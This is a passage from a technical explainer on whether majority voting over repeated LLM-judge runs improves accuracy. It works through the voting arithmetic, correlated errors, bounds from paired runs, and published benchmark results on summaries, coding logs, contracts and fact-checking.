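1 − 0.5^(k+1)

This is 94% after three verdicts and 97% after four, so a program that stops at 95% needs at least four runs. One that stops at 90% needs only three. In the example, it would stop after run 3 and return "yes", although the full vote comes out as "no". The "yes" would be correct, but only because of the order of the runs.

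The stopping rule should match the threshold. If three "yes" votes out of seven are enough to flag a reply, the program can stop at the third "yes" or the fifth "no". Stopping early makes the vote share less useful as a score, since some replies get three runs and others seven.

These rules require several runs even for an easy item. According to *Make Every Penny Count* (2024), adaptive consistency uses at least three samples per problem, and a similar method uses at least four. Taubenfeld and colleagues note that sampling runs one after another takes longer than sampling them all at once. Sequential sampling may also lose the discount on repeated prompts that makes ChainPoll cheaper.

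### Agreement as a training signal

A developer can also use agreement to train a judge, so that it needs less correction later. *Judge as A Judge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called ConsJudge. The judge sees a question, the correct answer and several responses, then picks the best and worst responses and explains its choice. It repeats this under eight prompts that use different combinations of four criteria: hallucination, completeness, coherence and agreement in meaning with the correct answer.

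Another model then converts each judgment, including its explanation, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The consistency score of judgment i is its average similarity to all k judgments:

S_i = (1/k) Σ_{j=1}^{k} cos(e_i, e_j)

Here, e_i is the list of numbers for judgment i, and the cosine is close to 1 when two judgments are similar. The researchers train the judge to prefer the highest-scoring judgment to the lowest-scoring one.

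The researchers tested the trained judges by having them choose among a chatbot's responses and checking how often the chosen response was correct. With Llama 3 8B as the judge, accuracy averaged 52.3% over three sets of questions, compared with 50.5% when the researchers picked the training pairs at random. For the larger Qwen2.5 14B, the difference was only 0.3 percentage points. Both judges' accuracy depended heavily on having the correct answer in the prompt, and Llama's fell to 41.1% without it.

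Training made the judges more consistent. The average similarity of Llama's judgments on HotpotQA rose from 0.75 to 0.89, but the training rewarded similarity, so the increase is little evidence that the judgments became more accurate.

One of the paper's examples shows the risk. The question asks for the virulence factors of anthrax (what enables it to cause disease), but the supposedly correct answer is "Bacillus anthracis", the name of the bacterium. The untrained judge preferred a response that listed actual virulence factors, such as lethal factor and edema factor. The trained judge chose a vague response that mentioned the bacterium, and Liu, Li and colleagues count this as a success.

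## When a majority vote helps: the arithmetic

Voting favours the verdict that a single run is more likely to give. So the gain over a whole set of texts depends on how many of them the judge usually gets wrong, and on how close the runs on each text are to an even split.

### Voting on one item

Let q be the per-item accuracy, the probability that a single run judges a given item correctly. Suppose the judge runs three times and the runs are independent, so the outcome of one doesn't change the odds for the others. All three are right with probability q³. Exactly two are right with probability 3q²(1 − q), because any of the three can be the wrong one. A majority needs at least two, so the vote is right with probability

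P_3(q) = q³ + 3q²(1 − q) = 3q² − 2q³

The change from a single run is

P_3(q) − q = q(1 − q)(2q − 1)

The gain is positive when q is above one half and negative when q is below it. It is largest, at 9.6 percentage points, when q is about 0.79.

For any odd number of runs, n, the vote is right with probability

P_n(q) = Σ_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} C(n, k) q^k (1 − q)^{n−k}

Here, k is the number of correct runs, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs are correct. The formula gives these accuracies:

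| q | 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 11 runs | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90.0% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.97% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 60.0% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 75.3% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 40.0% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 24.7% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 20.0% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 1.2% | 0% |

The upper half of the table illustrates a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. He assumed that voters judge independently and that each has the same probability, above one half, of being right (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*, 2021). Under these assumptions, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the group grows, approaching 100%. If the probability is below one half, accuracy falls toward zero instead. The theorem applies to choices between two options, such as yes-or-no verdicts.

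Items near one half need many more runs. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a bound on how often the majority returns the less likely verdict:

probability ≤ exp(−2n(q − ½)²)

Because the distance from one half is squared, an item at half that distance needs about four times as many runs for the same bound.

If a coin toss settles ties, adding one run to an odd number of runs doesn't make the vote more accurate. With two runs, the vote is right with probability q² + ½ × 2q(1 − q), which equals q, the accuracy of a single run. Liu proves the general result for every even number of runs, so four runs are no more accurate than three.

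### Averaging over easy and hard items

Suppose a judge checks 100 claims. On 80 of them, q is 0.9, and on the other 20 it is 0.2. A single run gets 72 of the easy claims and 4 of the hard ones right on average, for an accuracy of 76%. More runs have these effects:

| Runs | Accuracy | Easy claims gained since the previous row | Hard claims lost since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0% | | |
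| 3 | 79.8% | 5.76 | 1.92 |
| 5 | 80.5% | 1.56 | 0.92 |
| 7 | 80.4% | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 9 | 80.3% | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Limit | 80.0% | | |

Accuracy peaks at five runs because the easy claims have almost stopped improving by then, while the hard ones are still getting worse. Two more runs can change the result only if the earlier votes were split by one. For the easy claims, with q at 0.9, such close votes soon become rare. The hard claims are nearer an even split, so their votes stay close for longer and more runs keep turning correct results into wrong ones.

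Liu gives the exact change in an item's accuracy when the number of runs rises from 2m + 1 to 2m + 3:

C(2m + 1, m + 1) × [q(1 − q)]^(m+1) × (2q − 1)

The term q(1 − q) is 0.09 for the easy claims and 0.16 for the hard ones, so each step multiplies the ratio of claims gained to claims lost by 0.09/0.16, or about 0.56. The ratio starts at 3 and falls to 1.7, then to 0.95, where voting begins to lose more claims than it gains.

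As the number of votes grows, the majority is eventually right on every item with q above one half and wrong on every item with q below one half. Its accuracy approaches the share of items above one half plus half the share exactly at one half, which here is 80%.

Voting can raise accuracy while making the judge miss more hallucinations. Suppose the judge is lenient, and the 20 hard claims are the hallucinated ones. A single run catches 4 of them on average, a majority vote over three runs catches 2.1, and a vote over five catches only 1.2. Balanced accuracy falls from 55% to 53.8% and then 52.5%, while plain accuracy rises. A developer who looked only at plain accuracy would conclude that voting had improved the judge, even though the five-run vote misses about 19 of the 20 hallucinations.

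The accuracy of a single run doesn't reveal whether voting will help. Liu constructs five sets of items, all with a single-run accuracy of 75%, that respond to voting in completely different ways. The values below follow from the formula for P_n(q):

| Items in the set | 3 runs | 5 runs | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% always right, 25% always wrong | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 67% always right, 33% with q = 0.25 | 71.9% | 70.1% | 66.7% |
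| 58% always right, 21% with q = 0.6, 21% with q = 0.2 | 74.0% | 73.8% | 79.2% |
| 70% with q = 0.9, 30% with q = 0.4 | 78.6% | 78.9% | 70.0% |
| 49% always right, 51% with q = 0.51 | 75.3% | 75.4% | 100% |

The third set is the most misleading, because a developer who tried three and five runs would probably give up on voting just before it began to help. The last set would eventually reach 100%, but only with an impractical number of runs.

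Accuracy also rises and then falls with real models. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) found this with GPT-3.5 on 500 claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking benchmark with four possible labels, as the number of runs increased from 2 to 1,000. On one easy claim, the model gave the correct label 67% of the time, so voting settled on it. On a hard one, it gave the correct label 34% of the time and one wrong label 56% of the time, so voting settled on the wrong one. With more runs, accuracy rose steadily on the easy claims and fell steadily on the hard ones. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but the arithmetic applies to any judge that is usually wrong about some items.

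### Predicting the gain from two runs

To calculate the exact gain from voting, a developer needs to know how q varies across items, which takes many runs per item. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows how much a developer can learn from two runs per item. The developer runs the judge twice on each item in a labeled set and counts how often both runs are right, exactly one is right, or both are wrong.

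These counts give two averages. The mean of q, written μ, is the accuracy of a single run. The mean of q², written ν, is the share of items on which both runs are right, because two independent runs on an item are both right with probability q². ν is also called the second moment of q. The shares of the three outcomes are:

- **Both right:** ν
- **Exactly one right:** 2(μ − ν)
- **Both wrong:** 1 − 2μ + ν

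In the example with 100 claims, μ is 0.76 and ν is 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.04, or 0.656. Both runs are therefore right on 65.6% of claims, exactly one is right on 20.8%, and both are wrong on 13.6%.

The two averages also give the correlation of correctness between runs:

ρ = (ν − μ²) / (μ(1 − μ))

If every item has the same q, ρ is 0, and knowing that one run was right doesn't help predict whether the next will be. If the judge is always right on some items and always wrong on the rest, ρ is 1, and voting changes nothing. In the example, ρ is 0.43.

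The accuracy of a three-run vote is the average of 3q² − 2q³. Two runs give the average of q² but not the average of q³. They do limit it, though, because μ and ν are compatible with only some values. Liu finds the range by using the fact that q(q − a)² and (1 − q)(q − b)² can't be negative for any constants a and b between 0 and 1. With the best choices of a and b, the accuracy of three votes must lie between

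ν + 2(μ − ν)² / (1 − μ) and 3ν − 2ν² / μ

No narrower range is possible, since for each end there is a set of items that reaches it.

Voting is certain to help if the lower end is above μ. This simplifies to 2(μ − ν) > 1 − μ. The left side is the share of pairs with exactly one correct run. The right side is the error rate of a single run, which equals the share of pairs with both wrong plus half the share with exactly one wrong. Three votes are therefore guaranteed to beat one if

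**pairs with exactly one correct run are more than twice as common as pairs with both wrong.**

The example fails this test, because 20.8% is less than twice 13.6%. Given the pair counts, three-run accuracy could be anywhere from 74.6% to 83.6%. The actual figure is 79.8%, up from 76% for a single run, but the pair counts alone don't guarantee a gain. A judge that was always right on 58% of claims and had a q of 0.43 on the other 42% would produce the same pair counts, and voting would lower its accuracy from 76% to 74.6%.

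We can infer much less from two runs about large numbers of votes. For the same pair counts, Liu's bounds put the limiting accuracy between 55.2% and 96.8%. Changing q from 0.49 to 0.51 hardly affects the result of two or three runs, but it determines the majority result as the number of runs grows without limit.

The test requires fresh runs. In one experiment, Liu deliberately reused each response three times, as a server with a cache might. The first two responses then always agreed, so the test predicted no change from voting, but accuracy changed by up to 0.78 points once the vote included new responses. A developer also needs enough labeled items for reliable counts, and Liu widens the bounds to allow for sampling error.

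### Experiments on QNLI and QQP

Liu tested the method on two sets of yes-or-no questions. In QNLI, the task is to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, which resembles checking a claim against a reference text. In QQP, the task is to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. Three small open models answered 8,192 items from each set five times, at temperatures of 0.2, 1 and 2. They answered without written reasoning, so the results are more about repeated verdicts than repeated justifications.

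These are some of the results on QNLI. The first two columns of figures use the first two runs, and the last uses all five:

| Model | Temperature | Accuracy of one run | Correlation between runs | Gain from five votes, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2 | 80.7% | 0.88 | +0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 75.5% | 0.42 | +2.47 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.2 | 83.0% | 0.87 | +0.08 |
| Phi-4-mini | 2 | 80.2% | 0.52 | +1.98 |
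| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.2 | 84.2% | 0.98 | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 83.9% | 0.87 | +0.14 |

Voting helped most where the correlation was low. Qwen was the most accurate model but gained almost nothing, because it made nearly the same mistakes every time.

Voting can also reverse the ranking of two models. With one run, Phi at a temperature of 2 was 0.86 points less accurate than Llama at 0.2. With three votes it was 0.37 points ahead, and with five, 1.04 points. Someone who chose between them from single runs and then added voting would have picked the less accurate one.

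For Llama and Phi on QNLI, voting recovered only part of the accuracy lost at a higher temperature. Five votes at a temperature of 2 scored about 78% for Llama and about 82% for Phi, while a single run at 0.2 scored about 81% and 83%. These results don't support raising the temperature to make voting work.

Liu then tested the guarantee on new items, with 6,144 draws in each of two settings. In one, Llama compared longer pairs of questions from QQP. In the other, Phi answered QNLI questions, and a program picked the wording of the prompt at random for each run. Both used a temperature of 2:

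| | Llama on QQP | Phi on QNLI |
|---|---|---|
| **Exactly one run right** | 37.6% | 28.8% |
| **Both runs wrong** | 15.7% | 11.5% |
| **Guaranteed gain from three votes, after allowing for sampling error** | 0.70 points | 0.72 points |
| **Gain observed with a third run on 1,024 draws** | 3.22 points | 4.65 points |

Both settings meet the condition, and the observed gains were well above the guaranteed minimum. Voting was still not the best option for Phi, which scored 81.2% with three votes but 84.3% on the same items in a single run with a fixed, direct prompt. The guarantee covers only the gain over a single run of the same setup, and another prompt may do better with one run instead of three.

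The pair counts can also show that voting isn't worth trying. Going from one run to three changes an item's accuracy by at most q(1 − q), which is half the chance that two runs disagree on it, so overall accuracy can't change by more than half the disagreement rate. Qwen's two runs at a temperature of 0.2 disagreed on 51 of the 8,192 QNLI items, or 0.6%. Three votes could therefore add at most about 0.3 percentage points, or 0.46 after Liu allowed for sampling error and for having examined 18 settings.

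### Guarantees that assume one error rate

Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026) argue in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* that an ensemble of judges can make the risk of accepting a hallucination as small as a developer wants. The ensemble can be a single model that judges the same answer K times in separate conversations. The ensemble accepts the answer if more than half of the votes are for "correct".

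They assume that every vote has the same probability, f, of accepting a wrong answer, and that the votes are independent once we know whether the answer is right or wrong. If f is below one half, the probability that the majority accepts a wrong answer is at most

exp(−2K(½ − f)²)

With f at 25%, the exact binomial formula gives a risk of 15.6% for three votes and only 1.2% for 17.

Multiplying error rates works only if the votes are independent. If two independent votes each accept a wrong answer 25% of the time, both accept it 0.25 × 0.25, or 6.25%, of the time. But suppose that, out of 100 wrong answers, the judge always rejects the same 75 and always accepts the other 25. Its average error rate is still 25%, but two votes now both accept a wrong answer 25% of the time, and 17 votes all accept one just as often.

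When error rates differ between items, the probability that two votes are both wrong is the average of the squared error rates, which is larger than the square of the average. In the example with 100 claims, the average error rate is 24%, and its square is 5.8%. The actual share of claims on which both runs are wrong is 13.6%. Using the average for every claim makes voting look much better than it is:

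| Runs | Predicted accuracy if q is 0.76 for every claim | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| 3 | 85.5% | 79.8% |
| 5 | 90.7% | 80.5% |
| 7 | 93.8% | 80.4% |
| Limit | 100% | 80.0% |

Rautenberg and Schippkus limit their claims to a single task with a fixed input, which removes only some of the variation. One of their tasks is to find the sixth word of a sentence that begins "She wore a bright red striped shirt". The right answer is "striped", but a model could wrongly answer "red" or "shirt", and a judge might reliably reject one of these and accept the other.

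Their experiments can't reveal this problem because the judge was simulated. Qwen3 4B produced the answers, but a program generated the judge's votes by flipping each correct label independently with a probability of 25%. The results matched the formula because the program was designed to meet the formula's assumptions. Rautenberg and Schippkus take the match as evidence that independence is a reasonable assumption for simple tasks, but for the judge's votes it shows only that the arithmetic is correct.

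*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) uses language models to predict how individuals would vote. It presents a similar bound and acknowledges that its own runs violate the assumption. Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and five runs were no better than one for the groups whose votes the models predicted worst.

This difficulty is an old one in the study of juries, where votes are often correlated because the voters have seen the same misleading evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes restoring independence by considering each set of evidence separately. But the voters are then likely to be wrong more often than right for some of those sets, which breaks Condorcet's other assumption. An LLM judge's average q over all items may be well above one half, but the runs are correlated. If we consider one item at a time, fresh runs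 are independent, but q for that item may be below one half.

Under a weaker condition, more votes still never reduce overall accuracy: for any distance from one half, at least as many items must have a q that far above one half as have a q that far below it. The 100 claims don't meet this condition, because 20 have a q of 0.2 and none has a q of 0.8. If the set also included 20 claims with a q of 0.8, the gains on those claims would offset the losses on the 20 at 0.2, and overall accuracy would rise with every additional pair of runs.

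Using different models doesn't make the errors independent either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If the models had kept the same error rates but erred independently, their majority would have been right on about 94% of 1,000 items from the MNLI dataset. The actual majority was right on 72.0%, and the best single model on 71.8%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected under independence. Many of these items also divide human annotators, so some of the errors may be reasonable readings that the human majority didn't share.

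## Measured gains in accuracy and stability

Voting over three to five runs has usually raised a judge's accuracy by less than three percentage points, and some judges have gained nothing. Changing the judge or the wording of its prompt often matters more. Voting also adds little when the judge nearly always repeats its verdict, as some recent models do.

### Three votes on summaries

The test closest to checking a chatbot's reply against a source is Haldar and Hockenmaier's experiment on SummaC, a benchmark that combines six datasets of summaries with human labels. Three open models judged whether each of 5,212 summaries was consistent with its source. Each model ran three times at a temperature of 0.6. The last three columns give balanced accuracy:

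| Judge | Agreement between runs (alpha) | One run | Vote over three runs | Sampling switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Voting removed about 6–8% of each of the three judges' errors. For DeepSeek and Qwen, it also beat the best of the three single runs. But replacing DeepSeek with Qwen raised single-run accuracy by 9.6 points, almost four times the gain from voting with DeepSeek.

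The prompt asked these judges only for a 0 or a 1, so they did not write justifications. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reason internally before they answer, so their votes still combined several lines of reasoning. Llama does not, so its result reflects only repeated verdicts.

In a further experiment, Haldar and Hockenmaier told the judges to think step by step before answering. Votes over three runs then scored 60.8%, 71.6% and 80.4%, each slightly lower than before, and agreement between runs also fell slightly. They don't report the accuracy of a single run with this prompt, so we can't tell how much the vote contributed.

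Llama was by far the least consistent judge, yet it gained no more from voting than DeepSeek did. With two labels, chance disagreement is at most about 0.5, so Llama's alpha of 0.33 means that two of its runs disagreed on at most 34% of summaries. The same calculation gives at most 19% for DeepSeek and 11% for Qwen. Llama probably had the most verdicts that a vote could change, but it was right only 59% of the time, not much better than guessing. On many of the disputed summaries, its majority verdict was probably wrong about as often as it was right.

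Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching off sampling hurts performance, but their evidence is weak because the losses of 0.2 to 0.7 points are no larger than the standard deviation between single runs of the same judge. Without sampling, verdicts are more repeatable and about as accurate as those from a single sampled run, but the developer gives up the 1.4 to 3 points that voting would have added.

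### Checks of reports and coding logs

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested voting on much longer texts. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 checks, each of whether an AI agent's output meets one requirement. Human annotators supplied the right answers. Of these checks, 1,615 concern research reports, which average 7,100 tokens, and 843 concern logs of coding agents, which average 49,400 tokens.

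About 30% of the research checks are factual. They measure whether a report covers certain facts or evidence, so they are closer to a search for missing content than for false claims.

For the voting experiment, the researchers ran six judges nine times on a fifth of the benchmark, at a temperature of 1. Their score is balanced accuracy, averaged over categories of checks. The table shows the gain over a single run in points, first averaged over the six judges and then as the range from the worst to the best:

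| Votes | Research reports, average | Research reports, range | Coding logs, average | Coding logs, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 | −0.2 to 0.9 | 1.57 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| 5 | 0.55 | −0.1 to 1.1 | 1.85 | −0.1 to 4.3 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.1 to 1.2 | 1.80 | −1.3 to 4.5 |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 1.57 | −3.6 to 4.0 |

Most of the gain came from the first three to five votes. On coding logs, one judge, GPT-OSS-120B, got worse with more votes and ended 3.6 points below a single run. Peng and colleagues found that on 19.8% of these checks, most of its nine runs were wrong. Within that group, a single run was right 10.5% of the time, a vote over three runs 6.5% and a vote over five 4.4%. This decline is expected because, when a judge usually gets an item wrong, adding votes makes a wrong majority more likely.

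The figures for coding logs are less certain than they look. Only 17% of the coding-log checks have "not met" as the right answer, so the subset should contain about 29 such checks, with about three in planning, one of the four categories. A different verdict on one of those three could change a judge's overall score by about 4 points, as much as the largest gains in the table. Peng and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the gains.

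Judges of research reports were prompted to answer "yes" or "no" first and then briefly justify the answer, while judges of coding logs were prompted to give their reasoning first. The order probably mattered less than it would for older models, because all six judges also reasoned internally before writing anything.

Three rounds were also enough in *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition with Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (Jiang, Zhu et al., 2026), which tested a judge that decided whether a speech transcript kept the meaning of a reference text. In each round, the judge compared the two texts in both orders, and the round counted as a "yes" only if both verdicts were "yes". On 120 utterances, the correlation with human ratings was 0.854 for one round and 0.863 for a vote over three. Five and seven rounds did no better overall. The gain from three rounds is small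 compared with the standard deviation between repeated evaluations, which was 0.025 to 0.029 on each set of 40 utterances.

### How many runs settle a verdict

Yagubyan used far more runs than most researchers, but to answer a different question. He had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compare 29 pairs of responses 50 times each, at a temperature of 1. He then drew smaller numbers of runs at random and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. A single run matched it 86.6% of the time. This is how many runs it took to do better:

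| Questions | Runs for a 90% match | Runs for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| 14 easy ones (under 10% of runs dissented) | 1 | 3 |
| 15 hard ones (10% or more dissented) | 15 | More than 50 |

The target is the judge's own settled verdict, not the truth. Yagubyan calls the dissenting verdicts "incorrect", although he had no human labels for these pairs. If a judge preferred the worse response in 45 of 50 runs, the pair would count as easy and the five runs that chose the better response would count as errors. The figure of eleven runs is therefore a guide only to stability. GPT-OSS-120B's results on coding logs show that accuracy can fall while the verdict settles.

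The questions also involved choosing between two good responses, which received average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The order of the responses varied at random between runs, so position bias may account for some of the instability.

Factual verdicts may stabilize after fewer runs. On the three knowledge questions, fewer than 5% of runs differed from the majority verdict. Haldar and Hockenmaier's results also suggest this, since Qwen3 had an alpha of 0.79 when judging the consistency of summaries but only 0.56 when choosing between two chatbots' conversations.

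A single run is often enough when only the average over many items matters. In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions whose answers are lists, a judge scored 9,045 answers from each of three models five times. Between 86% and 90% of the answers got the same score every time. Differences in the other scores nearly cancelled out, and no model's average score moved by more than 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1. One run is therefore enough to compare these models, but not to decide whether a particular answer is safe to show to a user.

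### The effect of the prompt's wording

Repeated runs settle a verdict only for the prompt wording used. Yagubyan's reworded prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, even though each majority came from 20 runs. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because two sets of 20 runs on an evenly balanced question can easily have different majorities. The new prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so the two prompts differed by more than a few synonyms.

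Prompt wording also affected accuracy in RuVerBench. Peng and colleagues tried a strict prompt that told the judge to accept only explicit and complete evidence. On coding logs, it raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. The same small sample makes these figures uncertain, but both changes are at least twice as large as the biggest gain from voting. On research reports, score changes with the strict prompt ranged from −4 to +1 points.

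The effect was larger still in scientific fact-checking. Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, used an existing test set, MissciPlus, of 84 false claims that cite real studies but misrepresent them. They gave each judge a claim and the full text of the study, and asked for an explanation and one of three verdicts: correct, incorrect or not enough information. Each judge ran three times at a temperature of 0.1, with either a short prompt or a detailed one:

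| Judge | Prompt | Verdicts of "incorrect" | Claims with the same verdict in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Short | 32.5% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5 | Detailed | 74.6% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | Short | 39.7% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | Detailed | 73.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Short | 19.8% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Detailed | 44.6% | 100% |

The detailed prompt roughly doubled the share of false claims that each judge rejected. But the test included no true claims, so a prompt that made the judges reject more claims, true or false, would have scored just as well. The judges rejected more of the claims, 77–85%, when they had no study and relied on memory. Ghafoor and colleagues warn that the commercial models may have seen published reviews of these claims during training.

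### Whether stable judges leave less to gain

With the detailed prompt, Claude Opus 4.7's verdict on each claim was the same in all three runs, so a majority vote would change nothing, yet it rejected fewer than half of the claims. GPT-5's verdicts varied between runs on 27% of the claims, so a vote could have changed some of them.

How often runs disagree therefore limits how much voting can improve accuracy. Liu's arithmetic shows that, for yes-or-no verdicts, a vote over three runs can't change accuracy by more than half the rate at which two runs disagree. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, a GPT-5.5 judge matched a human on about 96% of 941 decisions, and two of its runs disagreed with each other about as often as each disagreed with the human. If that rate is 4% and every decision has two options, voting could add at most 2 percentage points. About half of each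 run's errors would also appear in the other.

In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested voting over repeated requests on contracts. The models had to decide whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it, which is much like checking a reply against a reference text. They returned only a label. Gemini 3.5 Flash received the same request 12 times for each of 30 statements. Its answer never changed for any statement, and 5 of the 30 answers were wrong. Across four models, a vote over three identical requests changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 points.

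Disagreement among a judge's repeated votes makes a gain possible but doesn't ensure one. Among the six judges in the RuVerBench experiment, Seed 2.0 Pro's score on coding logs varied least between runs, and voting never raised it by more than 0.6 points. GPT-OSS-120B's score varied somewhat more than DeepSeek V4 Flash's, but with nine votes DeepSeek gained 4 points and GPT-OSS-120B lost 3.6.

Some new models are much more consistent than their predecessors. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, had OpenAI models read the logs of coding agents that had failed at a task and name the step with the first mistake. Each judge read 20 of the logs three times. The researchers also included ten logs of successful attempts, to see whether the judges would report mistakes there:

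| Judge | Same answer in all three runs | Successful attempts with a reported mistake |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19 of 20 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 15 of 20 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Luna (a small model) | 8 of 20 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 of 20 | 4 of 10 |
| o3 | 5 of 20 | 3 of 10 |

The two most consistent judges were also the most likely to find fault with a successful attempt. Some of those faults may be real, because an agent can make a mistake and recover. But when Shen and colleagues restarted the failed agents just before and just after each of the 46 steps that GPT-6 Astra had named, the chance of success was no lower after the step in 30 cases. GPT-6 Astra's consistency is therefore little evidence that it finds the steps that lower the chance of success.

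GPT-5.5 repeated its answer on only 6 of these 20 logs, although its two runs in SkillForgeBench agreed on about 96% of decisions. At least part of the difference comes from the tasks. Two runs can disagree in many more ways when choosing among the about 60 steps in a log than when judging a single requirement.

Older judges were also highly stable. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) ran 12 of them five times at temperature zero, and agreement never fell below 95.5%. The small Gemma 2 9B was more consistent than GPT-4o. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference, with average agreement varying by less than 0.4 points across the three kinds of prompt.

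### What the extra runs cost

These are the gains over a single run, or a single round for the speech transcripts:

| Task | Judges tested | Runs per verdict | Calls per verdict | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (SummaC) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.2 to 2.5 points |
| Research reports (RuVerBench) | 6 | 5 | 5 | −0.1 to 1.1 points |
| Coding logs (RuVerBench) | 6 | 5 | 5 | −0.1 to 4.3 points |
| Contracts | 4 | 3 | 3 | −0.4 to 0.4 points |
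| Speech transcripts | 1 | 3 rounds | 6 | 0.009 in correlation |

For every call, the judge must read the prompt again and write a new justification. According to *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025), a model reads a token 10 to 100 times faster than it writes one. The paper's judges wrote only a few tokens per verdict, and all the judging for its experiments cost about $40. A judge that writes a long justification each time loses most of this speed advantage. The paper combined votes from different models and prompts. Four calls brought much of the benefit, and more than ten may have been redundant.

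Switching to a better judge can be a cheaper way to gain accuracy than voting over repeated runs of a weaker one. Norman and colleagues list both GPT-4o mini and GPT-OSS-120B at $0.15 per million input tokens in April 2026. On JudgeBench, where the judge must pick the objectively correct response from a pair, GPT-4o mini was right 67.6% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 85.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 95.6% but cost $5 per million input tokens. These prices exclude output tokens, which would add more to the cost of a model that reasons at length. Even so, running GPT-4o mini five times is unlikely to close a gap of almost 18 points.

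A developer might try to offset the cost of extra votes by putting several checks into one prompt. In RuVerBench, this had small and mixed effects on research reports. On coding logs, every judge did worse when a prompt contained four or five checks, often by more than 10 points, so combining checks there would lose far more accuracy than voting adds.

### Voting only on doubtful items

Most extra runs go to items on which the judge gives the same verdict every time. A three-run vote needs the third run only when the first two disagree, so stopping early when they agree gives the same verdicts as the full vote. Two of Qwen's runs disagreed on at most 11% of the SummaC summaries, so stopping early would take at most 2.11 runs per summary on average instead of three.

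The saving is larger for longer votes, but the verdicts no longer always match those of the full vote. The judge in the earlier example has a per-item accuracy of 0.9 on 80 claims and 0.2 on the other 20. If it runs twice on each claim, and three more times on the 20.8% of claims where the two runs disagree, it reaches 80.3% accuracy with an average of 2.6 runs per claim. A full five-run vote reaches 80.5% but takes almost twice as many runs.

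Yagubyan recommends 5 to 10 runs to find the borderline cases, then 20 to 50 runs on each of those. This makes sense if the aim is to learn which verdict the judge returns most often. For improving accuracy, the RuVerBench results give little reason to go beyond five runs.

It may be better to send the doubtful items to another judge. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) does this with JEV, a cheap model that returns a decision and a confidence level without written reasoning. A program accepts its confident verdicts and passes the rest to a stronger judge. On 3,744 items where JEV's confidence was at least 90%, JEV was right 94.7% of the time and GPT-6, the stronger judge, 94.4%, so paying for GPT-6 on those items would not have improved accuracy. The stronger judge is more useful on items where the two models disagree. When people reviewed 69 such items from JudgeBench, they sided with GPT-6 on 57 and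 with JEV on one.

For open-domain claims, the judge may be uncertain because it lacks facts, such as a date, that more voting can't supply. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a system that searches the web when the judge is uncertain, reruns the judge with the evidence it finds, and refers the item to a person if the judge is still uncertain.

All of these methods do extra work only when the judge's answers show some uncertainty, so they miss its confident errors. In a second set of 93 contracts, Zhang and colleagues asked four models about one statement per contract 12 times, in four formats. When all 12 answers agreed, they were still wrong 8–20% of the time, depending on the model.

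## Errors that repetition cannot remove, and what can

If a judge makes the same mistake in every run, voting cannot correct it. Correcting it takes something new, such as the missing source, a clearer criterion or a judge with different knowledge. In the experiments so far, supplying the right source has helped more than adding a second model, because different models often make the same mistakes.

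### How a judge comes to be wrong every time

A judge may reason from a false premise, such as that the Eiffel Tower opened to the public on 31 March 1889. More careful reasoning from that premise won't correct the error.

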